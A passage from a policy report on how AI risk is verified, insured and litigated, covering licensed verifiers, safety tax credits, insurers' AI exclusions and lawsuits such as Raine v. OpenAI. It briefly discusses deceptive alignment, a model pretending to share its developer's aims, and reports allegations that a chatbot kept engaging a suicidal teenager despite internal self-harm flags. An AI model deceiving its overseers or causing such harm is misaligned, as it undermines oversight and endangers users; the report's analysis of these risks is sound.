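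| Federal FRONTIER Act | Licensed IVOs, which the largest developers would have to hire | Reports to federal overseers | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent auditors | A yearly audit, as a legal duty for large developers | Signed in July 2026, with audits from 2028 |

Virginia has also told a state commission to study the IVO model. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a leaked draft from Anthropic that strengthened the bill in some respects and weakened it in others. The draft would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz did not think it clearly better than passing nothing.

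These schemes do not all measure the same thing. Supporters of IVOs talk about checking safety outcomes, but the FRONTIER Act would have them audit developers' risk management, which is closer to certifying against ISO/IEC 42001 than to measuring a failure rate. This is understandable, because nobody can measure how often catastrophes happen, but a developer could pass such an audit while its models became more dangerous.

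The size of the legal benefit affects which precautions a firm takes. Suppose a certificate requires the online retailer to have staff approve refund promises but not to limit the agent's access to customer records. The limit would cost $30,000 a year and prevent $100,000 of expected loss from leaks. A retailer that had to pay for every leak would add the limit, but a complete shield, as under SB 813, would remove that financial reason to do so. If the certificate only halved the retailer's chance of losing in court, the limit would still save the retailer $50,000, which is more than it costs, so the retailer would add it. Connecticut's partial benefit is therefore the safer design while standards are incomplete.

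A developer that signs and follows the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, has a simpler way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The code also asks developers of the most capable models to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, carry more legal weight because the law presumes that a firm following one meets the requirements it covers. The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, so firms have had to prepare for parts of the Act without these standards.

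### Tax credits for certified systems

A government could also reward customers for choosing certified systems. Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Usage Credit", a tax reduction of perhaps 10% of what businesses and individuals spend on AI services that hold a rigorous safety certificate. The proposal follows the American tax credit for energy-efficient appliances, which led foreign manufacturers to redesign their products for the American market. A credit on AI use could similarly influence developers that American law cannot reach directly.

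If the online retailer paid five cents per conversation for its model (an invented price), it would spend $100,000 a year and save $10,000 by choosing a certified one. A law firm with the same bill would also save $10,000, although its mistakes might be far more expensive. The credit therefore gives developers a reason to pass the test but does little to get safer systems to the businesses where failures cost the most.

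The credit also makes AI cheaper to use, and more use means more failures. If certified systems failed 5% less often per use than others but customers used them 10% more, total failures would rise by 4.5%. If certified systems failed half as often per use, the same increase in use would still leave 45% fewer failures. So the proposal depends on certified systems being considerably safer than others.

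Arbel wants the certificate to cover robustness to hostile inputs, resistance to deceptive alignment (a model pretending to share its developer's aims), interpretability of the model's main reasoning, and safeguards against autonomous misuse. Red teams can already test robustness, though their results depend on the attackers. Deceptive alignment is much harder to test for. METR's reviewers had a leading developer's internal report and were still not confident that its methods would reveal a serious problem, so an ordinary certifier could hardly guarantee to a tax office that a model is free of it. Arbel accepts that a full set of criteria may not exist yet, and suggests starting with common-sense requirements and updating them once or twice a year.

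The proposal also includes an "AI Safety Charter", which would give priority in government purchasing and faster security clearances to firms that lead on safety, and would create a presidential medal for safety research. Arbel argues that firms can game tax credits but cannot reliably fake prestige, because they cannot fake the achievement needed to top a public leaderboard. This is too optimistic, since a leaderboard is a set of benchmark scores, and developers can train their models on the likely questions whether the reward is money or prestige.

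### Who should do the verifying

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue for the system of licensed private regulators that Bova and colleagues modelled. They argue that governments struggle to turn legal goals into technical requirements, and that if industry writes the standards, companies make choices about values that should belong to voters. Under their proposal, the government would set a target, such as a maximum frequency of fraudulent transactions, and a private regulator would have to show that it could meet the target to get a licence. (Clark works at Anthropic, which would have to hire such a regulator.) Dean Ball, who has compared such an arrangement to bank supervision, argues for a version called "private governance", which the non-profit Fathom has turned into model legislation.

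This proposal's best feature is that it would give competing regulators a reason to invent better measurements. Hadfield and Clark imagine a private regulator that requires banks to let its software sample their transactions automatically. A regulator that sampled 300,000 of the retailer's live conversations each year would expect to find about 30 false promises, which is much better evidence than an annual visit to check the paperwork. Private regulators could also work in many countries at once, with a licence from each.

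Weil objects that under a system of independent verification organisations (IVOs), developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, and would choose lenient ones. Companies issuing securities similarly shopped for the best credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, and competition made the rating agencies less strict. Supporters of IVOs reply that the government can revoke the licence of any verifier that passes firms too easily. Weil answers that a government with enough expertise to notice would hardly need private verifiers.

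Revoking verifiers' licences can work where failures are common enough to count. Suppose a strict verifier certifies 50 retailers that average two database leaks a year in total, while a lenient verifier's 50 retailers average four. If the government revokes the licence of any verifier whose clients have five or more leaks in a year, it will catch the lenient one 37% of the time and wrongly punish the strict one 5% of the time. If it instead waits for five years of data and revokes at 16 or more leaks, it will catch the lenient one 84% of the time, with about the same chance of punishing the strict one. By then, the lenient verifier's clients will have had about ten more leaks than the strict verifier's. Counting failures would not work at all for a catastrophe that might happen once a century.

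A government could also test verifiers before any failure occurs. It could secretly give each verifier a system with known faults and count how many it finds, or repeat a random sample of inspections. Both require some expertise, but much less than inspecting every developer, so Weil's answer is too strong. The government could also assign verifiers to developers itself, which would remove the verifiers' reason to be lenient. A harder problem is that a state with five or fewer verifiers may hesitate to close one that many firms depend on. Withholding payment, as in Bova and colleagues' vigilant incentive, is a milder penalty and therefore a more believable threat.

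Weil proposes that insurers take over the verifiers' role. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and an insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would have to pay the resulting claims. The insurer could hire the same specialists as an IVO, or hire the IVO itself. Underwriters Laboratories began this way, with backing from fire insurers. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and Weil thinks this arrangement still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt. That reason does not apply when a developer's model attacks the computers of someone who isn't a customer.

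Weil also claims that the government could oversee insurers without expertise in AI, because it would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent. But whichever office did this would still need that expertise. To set a sensible minimum, somebody has to estimate how much damage a developer could do. To check that an insurer is solvent, the government has to know how many of its policies one faulty model could affect.

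An insurer's incentive to judge risk accurately also extends only to losses it can pay. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, and its insurer has $1 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer's own expected loss is at most $1 million, so it has reason to charge for only 1% of the risk. Weil concedes that premiums are unlikely to reflect extreme risks, and that an insurer has no more at stake in those risks than a paid auditor does. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, far more than any private insurer could pay.

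For extreme risks, Weil would make insurers disclose their assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and would keep some public oversight. Courts could award punitive damages for near misses, in proportion to the catastrophe that nearly happened. Weil also argues that most precautions against insurable losses, such as better security and closer monitoring of agents, also reduce extreme risks. That is plausible for security, but a developer would get little reward for a precaution that helped only in the worst case, such as delaying a model because nobody could tell whether it was misaligned.

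Weil also suggests that leading AI developers could share the cost of a catastrophe, which comes closer to solving the problem of lenient verifiers. The owners of American nuclear reactors can similarly be made to contribute to the damages after an accident at any other reactor. If five developers had equal shares, each would owe $20 billion for a $100 billion catastrophe that a rival caused. They would then have good reason to object when a rival hired a lenient auditor, and the expertise to recognise one.

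## What insurers and their customers say and do

An insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk, so its decisions about what to cover are evidence of what it thinks it can measure. Survey answers are weaker evidence, because respondents lose no money by answering wrongly. In surveys, most businesses say they want AI insurance, and underwriters say they are only moderately worried about AI losses. Yet by September 2026 more than 60 American insurance groups had applied to exclude AI from some of their policies.

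### What businesses say they would pay

*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports a survey by the Geneva Association, whose members are chief executives of insurance companies. In February 2025 the association polled 600 people who make or influence their firms' insurance decisions, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. The 22 questions covered how the firms used generative AI, what had gone wrong, which AI risks they wanted to insure, and how much extra they would pay.

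More than 90% of the firms surveyed wanted cover for generative AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. That share was over 70% among firms with more than 50 employees and less than 40% among the smallest firms. Cybersecurity was the most common worry, followed by liability to customers and suppliers.

Jia and colleagues call the willingness to pay "surprisingly high" and advise caution. Everyone in the sample already used generative AI at work and had bought or renewed insurance in the past three years, so the results don't apply to businesses in general. The price question didn't specify a limit, a deductible or which losses would be covered. If the online retailer spends $500,000 a year on insurance (an invented figure), an extra 10% is $50,000, an eighth of the $400,000 premium that its agent's expected loss would justify. The retailer could therefore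 truthfully say in a survey that it would pay 10% more and still turn down every realistic quote.

More than 60% of the medium and large firms also believed that their existing policies covered generative AI, which would give them no reason to buy separate cover. Some may be right that they are covered, but they are probably relying on silent cover, under policies that don't mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies are silent on AI and that this could lead to disputed claims.

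Demand was highest among firms that used generative AI most often or had already suffered a severe failure. These firms may have more to protect, but adverse selection would produce the same pattern.

Brokers expect selling AI insurance to be more difficult than the survey suggests. In *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance* (Snape, 2026), Neil Kessler, chief executive of CRC Specialty, says that businesses recognise the exposure but that it will be harder to persuade them to make room for the cover in their insurance budgets.

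### What underwriters think of their clients' precautions

The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the firms that manage underwriting at Lloyd's of London, announced its survey in *LMA survey maps underwriters’ views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026). The survey drew 144 responses in mid-2025, 94% of them from underwriters. Of the respondents, 45% considered their clients' precautions against particular AI losses adequate to keep the risk acceptable in most cases, 37% considered them adequate to reduce the risk of a severe loss, and 18% considered them inadequate.

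Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) seems to contradict this. It surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in August and September 2025, and only 21% reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

| | Lloyd's Market Association | Deloitte |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Mostly underwriters, about their clients | Company leaders, about their own firms |
| What they judged | Precautions against a particular loss, from any kind of AI | Governance of autonomous agents |
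| Standard | "Adequate" | "Mature" |
| Share meeting it | 45% in most cases, plus 37% for severe losses | 21% |

Both results could be correct. A shop that uses AI only to draft product descriptions, and has an employee read each one, takes adequate precautions but doesn't need mature governance for agents. Only 23% of the companies in Deloitte's survey were using agents even moderately at the time, although 74% expected to within two years. The 79% without mature governance therefore include many firms that had little to govern. If they adopt agents as quickly as they expect, the lack of mature governance will matter much more.

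The underwriters' confidence also rests on little evidence. The Lloyd's Market Association wrote 65 loss scenarios but reported on only the four with the most responses, and the fourth had just six. For mistakes in professional advice, 17 of 19 respondents (89%) thought clients managed the risk adequately. Even if those 19 were a random sample of underwriters, the true share could be anywhere from 67% to 99%. Many respondents found the questions hard to answer because insurers collect little information about clients' use of AI and have few claims to learn from. The association describes the results as opinions rather than data.

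### The standard exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk, writes standard policy language for American insurers. In January 2026 it made available three generative AI exclusions that insurers can choose to add to liability policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's descriptions of them.

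| Form | Cover it changes | What it excludes if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation. If the retailer's agent advised a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injured them, the first form would remove the retailer's cover but the second would not. None of the forms makes much difference to false refund promises, because these cause purely financial loss, which general liability insurance does not usually cover.

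Other insurers have gone further. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, describe "absolute" AI exclusions that the insurer Berkley has applied to its cover for company directors, professional mistakes and managers of employee benefits. They remove cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, points out that a firm could lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentions AI in the complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

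Such breadth is hard to justify by the risk alone. The Lloyd's Market Association observes that relying on AI for a tax calculation may resemble relying on junior staff, though perhaps on a different scale. An insurer that already covers trainees' mistakes can use that experience as a starting point for pricing the same mistakes made by software.

Applications for AI exclusions are easier to count than policies that contain them. According to Allen, more than 60 property and casualty groups have filed to adopt the exclusions, mostly using the ISO forms, and state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests. Insurers do not have to use an approved exclusion. AIG, for example, has approval but has said it has no current plans to use it. A lawyer whom Jergler interviewed expects insurers to start using the exclusions soon. Allen reports that no institution has a national picture of what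 the exclusions leave uninsured.

Allen also cites a table of 14 AI risks and eight types of business insurance, which the Geneva Association adapted from the broker Aon's work. Of its 112 cells, 90 are marked "excluded". A firm needs only one policy to cover each risk, so the rows that matter are those in which every cell is marked "excluded". If every risk had cover under exactly one type of policy, 98 cells would still be marked "excluded", but a firm that bought all eight policies would have no gaps.

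For now, the bigger uncertainty probably comes from policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI. Allen cites a July 2026 industry report that put more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents under this "silent cover", which no insurer had priced. Verisk is considering further exclusions for agents.

An insurer that excludes AI claims gives customers no discount for safety, but a solvent retailer may become more careful than it was with insurance because it has to pay its own claims. A start-up with few assets won't, and the people it harms lose the insurer that might have paid them.

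### Policies that name AI

A few insurers sell affirmative cover, which names AI losses as insured. Allen describes the main products.

| Insurer | What the policy pays for | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | An AI system that performs worse than an agreed accuracy or error rate | The two sides set the target for one defined use |
| Armilla | Underperformance, hallucinations, other inaccuracies and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million |
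| Testudo | Lawsuits over a firm's use of generative AI | For medium and large firms; covers claims made during the policy period |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Losses from AI agents | Up to $50 million; requires an AIUC-1 certificate with quarterly tests |
| AXA XL | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights, violations of the EU's AI Act | Only for a firm's own generative models, not for services such as ChatGPT |

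CFC, another insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. In China, the state-controlled insurer PICC has piloted cover for generative AI that infringes copyright or damages someone's reputation.

The trigger for payment matters as much as the limit. The retailer could buy a performance policy with a target of one false refund promise in 5,000 conversations. Its agent normally makes one in 10,000, so the policy would pay nothing for the usual 200 a year. If a faulty update raised the rate to one in 2,500 for a month, the agent would make about 67 false promises instead of the 33 the target allows. At $600 for each promise above the target, the policy would pay about $20,000. A litigation policy would pay only if customers made claims, and few people sue over $600. The litigation policy would be much more useful after a database leak, which could lead to a class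 action but would not count towards the rate of false promises.

A performance policy also gives the insurer a reason to charge less for a better test result. An agent that makes one false promise in 6,000 conversations would miss the target by chance in about 14% of ordinary months, while the retailer's agent would almost never miss it. An insurer that charged both firms the same premium would overcharge the retailer.

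It is much less clear whether insurers actually give such discounts. In the products Allen describes, insurers use tests and questions about governance to help decide whether a firm can buy cover at all. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages before insuring its performance, and Beazley's underwriters require firms to answer questions about how they govern AI. Allen gives no example of a firm that paid less because it scored better. Francis-Pike and colleagues say some insurers are still considering whether to base cover and price on a client's controls.

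The limits are large enough for many ordinary firms. A $25 million policy would pay for the retailer's $5 million leak five times over. The retailer may need it, because OpenAI's standard terms cap what a business customer can recover at the fees it paid in the previous 12 months. If the retailer paid OpenAI $100,000 a year, it could recover at most that much, or 2% of the cost of the leak. (Leading developers do promise to protect business customers against copyright claims.)

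Insurance limits are far too low for AI developers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors cost $1.5 billion, five times as much.

### Why insurers exclude AI

Insurers might exclude AI because they can't measure the risk, because one fault could cause losses at many customers at once, or because nobody knows what courts will decide. Which reason applies matters to a government, because better tests would help with only the first.

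Some direct evidence indicates that insurers lack the measurements. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks. The Geneva Association assessed generative AI against nine standard conditions for an insurable risk. Generative AI did worst on the largest possible loss, the average loss, and information asymmetry, meaning that customers know more about their own risk than the insurer does.

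Allen illustrates the problem of the average loss with cases ranging from Air Canada's C$812 to Anthropic's $1.5 billion. But these cases are very different in kind, and include $25 million that criminals stole from the engineering firm Arup with a deepfake and $110 million that a plaintiff is demanding from Google, which may never have to pay it. General liability insurance covers losses as different as a broken vase and a fatal fire, and insurers can price it because they have long records of each kind of claim. They also need separate records for a retailer's refund errors and a developer's use of copyrighted books.

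The information problem is more serious, but insurers could do more about it. The underwriters at Lloyd's were guessing about their clients partly because they had not asked for data. An insurer could test the agent of a firm like the retailer for a few hundred dollars, so the firm's risk could largely be measured but has not been.

Correlated loss better explains the low limits. Kevin Kalinich of Aon says insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. This concern would be greatest for a general insurer that covers thousands of firms using the same model, and smaller for a specialist with only a few customers. But it doesn't explain an exclusion as broad as Berkley's. An insurer worried only about shared faults could cap its total payout for any one fault and still cover each client's own mistakes.

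Unsettled law fits Berkley's wording better. A liability insurer often has to pay for a client's defence based on what the complaint alleges, even if the claim is weak, so it has reason to exclude "alleged" uses of AI. The number of American lawsuits over generative AI rose by 137% between 2024 and 2025, according to Testudo, which sells insurance against them. When a policy doesn't mention AI, it is also uncertain whether the insurer must pay at all. Better testing of AI would not have helped insurers predict a February 2026 ruling in which a Delaware judge found that more than 20 of them had no duty to defend Meta against thousands of claims about social media addiction.

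Insurers also have a commercial motive for excluding AI risks. Gretchen Hoff Varner, a lawyer who has advised insurers on AI exclusions, compares these exclusions to those for cyber risk, which insurers removed from general policies and then sold as a separate product. An insurer might therefore exclude a risk it expects to be able to price.

For ordinary deployers, the main obstacles to insurance seem to be missing data and uncertain law, since adequate coverage limits are available and specialist insurers are willing to sell. For the leading developers, the size and correlation of the possible losses would remain an obstacle even if every test were accurate.

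### Four proposals for government

In a paper published in September 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, Allen argues that insurers have become the main regulators of AI in the United States by refusing to cover it. The paper proposes four responses.

1. Build an incident database at NIST like the one Trout and colleagues recommend, and require reports by law of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
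2. Convene state and federal regulators to recommend how broad exclusions should be, map what businesses cannot insure, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI, excludes it or is silent.
3. Prepare a government backstop for catastrophic losses, which would pay only after insurers and then an industry-wide pool had paid their shares.
4. License independent verification organisations and speed up work on the standards they would check.

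Fathom funded the research and devised the verification organisations in the fourth proposal. This is a reason to examine that proposal especially closely, but it has little bearing on the other three.

The declarations in the second proposal would improve measurement the most at the lowest cost. Lloyd's imposed a similar rule for cyber risk, starting in July 2019. An insurer that has agreed in writing to cover AI losses has a reason to ask about a client's AI, charge for the risk and record AI claims separately. Some insurers would respond by excluding AI, as Allen accepts, but their customers would at least find out before a loss.

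The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies, and they expect a specialised market to develop as it did for cyber risk. Allen replies that better information would help that market develop sooner, and that if Abraham and Sharkey are right, the backstop would cost nothing because it would never pay out.

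The second part of this reply is too favorable to the backstop, because a free guarantee has an expected cost even in years when nobody uses it. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of a $100 billion catastrophe, and insurers and the industry pool would pay the first $20 billion. The government's expected cost is $80 million a year, and the developers have that much less reason to prevent the catastrophe. Charging them for the guarantee would help, but to set the charge the government would have to estimate the same risk that insurers say they cannot price. Allen's advice to collect loss data first and add the backstop last is therefore sound.

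### The missing premiums and claims

Neither survey collected data on premiums or claims, and Allen gives the limits of the new policies but not their prices. To find out whether good test results justify a discount, a researcher would need to know how many AI policies each insurer has sold, each customer's AI use, premium and test results, and which customers later made claims. Insurers can keep all of this private and have a commercial reason to do so.

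The market may also be too small to show yet whether test results predict claims. Suppose, for illustration, that 4% of firms with poor test results make a claim each year, compared with 2% of firms with good ones. An insurer would need about 1,140 policyholders in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

An insurer that covers only certified firms could learn from its claims records that those firms have few losses, but not whether uncertified firms have more. It could find out by also covering some firms that narrowly failed the certification test, at a higher premium and with a low coverage limit, and comparing their claims with those of firms that narrowly passed.

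## Liability: how courts and statutes use evidence of risk

Liability insurers pay what their customers owe, so whether a better test result means fewer claims depends partly on what claimants have to prove. Every claimant must show harm and its cause, and what else they must show depends on the liability rule.

| Rule | What the claimant must also prove | Measurements that help |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The firm took less care than a reasonable firm would have | Failure rates with and without a precaution, its price, and what the firm knew |
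| Product defect | The product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or a safer design was available | Surveys of what users expect; failure rates of other designs |
| Pure strict liability | Nothing | None, beyond evidence of the harm and its cause |

American lawyers call defect claims "strict product liability" because it doesn't matter how careful the maker was, but the claimant still has to prove that the product was defective.

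Suppose that a health chatbot's bad advice causes ten serious injuries a year, each costing $1 million, and that a filter costing $3 million a year would prevent six of them. Under pure strict liability, the court only has to find that the chatbot caused each injury, and the developer pays $10 million. The court doesn't need to know that the filter exists. With the filter, the developer would pay $7 million ($3 million for the filter and $4 million in damages), saving $3 million a year.

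But the developer has to decide on the filter before the injuries happen. If its own tests lead it to expect four injuries a year instead of ten, it will expect the filter to prevent only $2.4 million of harm and will leave it out. That mistake costs the developer $3 million a year, so it has good reason to pay for better tests. Under negligence, a court that made the same mistake would find that the developer had taken reasonable care and owed nothing, so the developer would have no financial reason to discover the error. In *Restraining ChatGPT*, Sarel says the choice between the two rules should depend partly on this incentive to acquire information.

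Under any liability rule, a claim can fail because the family cannot prove causation. Suppose that in a large group of users in crisis, 100 would have died with or without a chatbot, and the chatbot's answers led to 30 more deaths. The chance that the chatbot caused any particular death is 30 in 130, or 23%. Civil courts usually require proof that causation is more likely than not, so on these figures alone every family would lose. Statistics alone would be enough only if the chatbot more than doubled the number of deaths. Families need evidence about the individual, and the best source is usually the chat log.

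### Whether a chatbot is a product

Defect law applies to products, and American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is one. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, claiming that its design choices caused her son's death. The company argued that its app was a service. The court found that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

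This distinction affects what a claimant should measure. A single harmful answer looks like expression, while a chatbot's tendency to continue a conversation after its software has detected a crisis looks more like design. A tester can measure that tendency by counting how often it happens.

OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. A San Francisco court coordinated 12 cases against the company in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, and whether ChatGPT is a product was still a central question (Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes the newest case). If OpenAI wins on this point, the families will have to rely mainly on negligence.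 If it loses, they will be helped considerably by one of California's tests for defects, which requires the maker to prove that a design's benefits outweigh its risks once a claimant shows that the design caused the harm. OpenAI would then have to produce the measurements, which is sensible because it has the data.

Treating generative AI as a service carries its own legal risks. In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI over a person's use of ChatGPT to conduct a lawsuit without a lawyer, accusing OpenAI of practising law without a licence, among other things. The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out that Nippon's complaint mentions ChatGPT's success on the bar exam. A score that helps to sell a model may therefore also help a claimant argue that the model should meet a professional's standard of care.

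### A refund, an invented crime and a death

Jake Moffatt won his case against Air Canada with the help of a screenshot of its chatbot's answer. No expert was needed to see that the answer contradicted the airline's published policy. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, a defence much like the one Air Canada tried without success.

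AI agents make it harder to trace a harm to a person's decision. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts treat an AI system's features as evidence about the people who built and used it. Its safety architecture would be evidence of their standard of care, and its ability to predict consequences would be evidence of their foresight. A court could examine these features when an agent did something nobody had told it to do. But to decide whether the safeguards were adequate, the court would still need to know how well they worked and how much better ones would cost.

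Mark Walters, an American radio host, lost a defamation case against OpenAI partly because he had not shown what a reasonable company in its position would have done differently. In 2023, ChatGPT generated a false statement for a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. The journalist soon discovered the error and never published the claim. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The judge's other reasons included that Walters had suffered no recoverable damage. OpenAI had presented evidence of its efforts to reduce errors and its warnings to users. Walters argued that a careful company would not have released a system that it knew produced false statements, but the judge thought this amounted to strict liability.

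A claimant with the same complaint could now offer better evidence. Hallucination rates differ widely among leading models, which suggests that developers can make a model more likely to decline questions it can't answer correctly. OpenAI could reply that the questions used to measure those rates are not about people's reputations. The number of false accusations its model makes per 1,000 questions about named people would be more persuasive, especially if a rival model made far fewer.

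The wrongful-death cases involve much more evidence from inside the company. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, his parents claim design defect, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. They say that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them (Fortune, 2025).

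The family's lawyers also cite OpenAI's rules for the model and its test schedule. In July 2022, OpenAI's guidelines required the model to refuse conversations about self-harm. Before the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, TIME reports, the company changed them to say that the model should not end such a conversation and must not encourage self-harm. The lawyers say OpenAI tested the model for a week instead of months. Another plaintiff, in Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), alleges that chief executive Sam Altman overruled the safety team to meet this schedule. A short test does not prove negligence by itself, but the families will have a stronger case if they can show that a longer one would have revealed the problem and that OpenAI could have fixed it.

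OpenAI relies on the same chat logs. It told the court in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that Adam had told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). Both sides' counts could be correct, but neither shows whether ending the conversation or calling for help would have saved him. The case was still part of the coordinated group in December 2026, and judges elsewhere may reach different conclusions from similar evidence. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a federal judge let one case continue alongside a related case in state court.

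### What a company's own warnings prove

In February 2026, a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning", and families of the victims are suing the company for failing to tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). Later suits also allege that public relations officials overrode the safety team's recommendation to refer the account. OpenAI disputes this description of its decision-making (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

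A warning of this kind makes it harder for a company to claim ignorance. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. OpenAI would find it harder to argue this about an account that its own staff had discussed.

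A court that sees only one flagged account can easily overestimate the risk the flag indicated. Suppose 5,000 accounts received the same flag in a year and two of their owners went on to attack someone. The flag then indicated a 1 in 2,500 chance of an attack. Reporting every such account might still be right, but the court needs to know how many innocent people the police would have visited. A recommendation by trained staff who had read the messages would be much stronger evidence than an automatic flag, unless they recommended reporting nearly everyone.

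### When a test becomes evidence against the tester

A company that neither monitors its users nor tests its models will have no flags or bad test results for a claimant to find. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that defendants may win on the legal questions and still have to hand over internal tests and risk assessments well before trial.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new chatbot has a fault that will cause $10 million of harm. A $500,000 test would reveal the fault, and repairing it would cost $4 million. Testing the chatbot, and repairing it if necessary, costs $1.3 million on average, which is less than the expected harm of $2 million, so the test is worth running.

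Now suppose that victims always win if a document shows that the firm knew of the fault, but win only 30% of the time without one. A firm that does not test expects to pay

20% × 30% × $10 million = $600,000.

This is less than $1.3 million, so the firm does not test.

One proposed remedy is a legal privilege that keeps test results out of court, like the one American hospitals have for information they prepare for patient-safety organisations. It would not help in this example. A firm with the privilege that learned of the fault would expect to pay $3 million in damages, which is less than the $4 million repair, so it would not make the repair and has no reason to buy the test. If a regulator forced it to test, it would still leave the fault in place. Without the privilege, a firm that had to test would make the repair, because it would otherwise pay the full $10 million.

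Compulsory testing therefore works better when claimants can use the results. But testing costs $500,000 for every new chatbot, including the four in five that have no fault. A firm would also prefer a test too weak to find anything, so the regulator would have to specify the test or choose the tester.

Courts could achieve something similar by treating the failure to run a standard test as negligence. A firm that skipped the test would then expect to pay $2 million. Participants in a 2024 RAND panel thought developers' duty of care was likely to expand in this direction, to include impact studies before release and monitoring afterwards. Saunders-Medina (2025), in *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence*, also records their worry that judges often lack the expertise to evaluate complex AI systems. An agreed test would make the judge's job much easier, but none exists yet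 for most harms from generative AI.

Existing law protects firms more from having their repairs used as evidence against them than from having their tests used that way. American federal courts do not let claimants use a later repair to prove that a firm was negligent or its product defective, because firms might otherwise delay repairs. California has a similar rule for negligence but does not apply it to strict product liability. If ChatGPT legally counts as a product, the families may therefore be able to show a jury the safeguards that OpenAI added after Adam Raine's death. The improvement in OpenAI's published test results during 2025 could also help them argue that a safer design was possible. OpenAI would answer that it had not yet developed those safeguards at the time.

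A firm can also keep fewer records. Courts can penalize a party for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but usually not for routinely deleting its logs before then. A law could require firms to keep logs for a fixed period, though users would lose some privacy. In April 2026, a judge ordered OpenAI to give a woman's lawyers the chat logs of an ex-boyfriend she accused of stalking her (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). The order may well have been justified, but people tell chatbots things they would not want a court to read. Hackers also have reason to steal stored conversations. If keeping them for longer doubled the cost of the online retailer's database leak to $10 million, the retailer's expected loss from leaks would rise by $200,000 a year.

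### Statutes that reward measured care

A statute can reward a firm for testing its AI. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a few intentional abuses, such as developing AI to encourage self-harm. A firm has a defence if it discovers a violation through red teaming or other tests, or if it discovers one through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or a similar framework.

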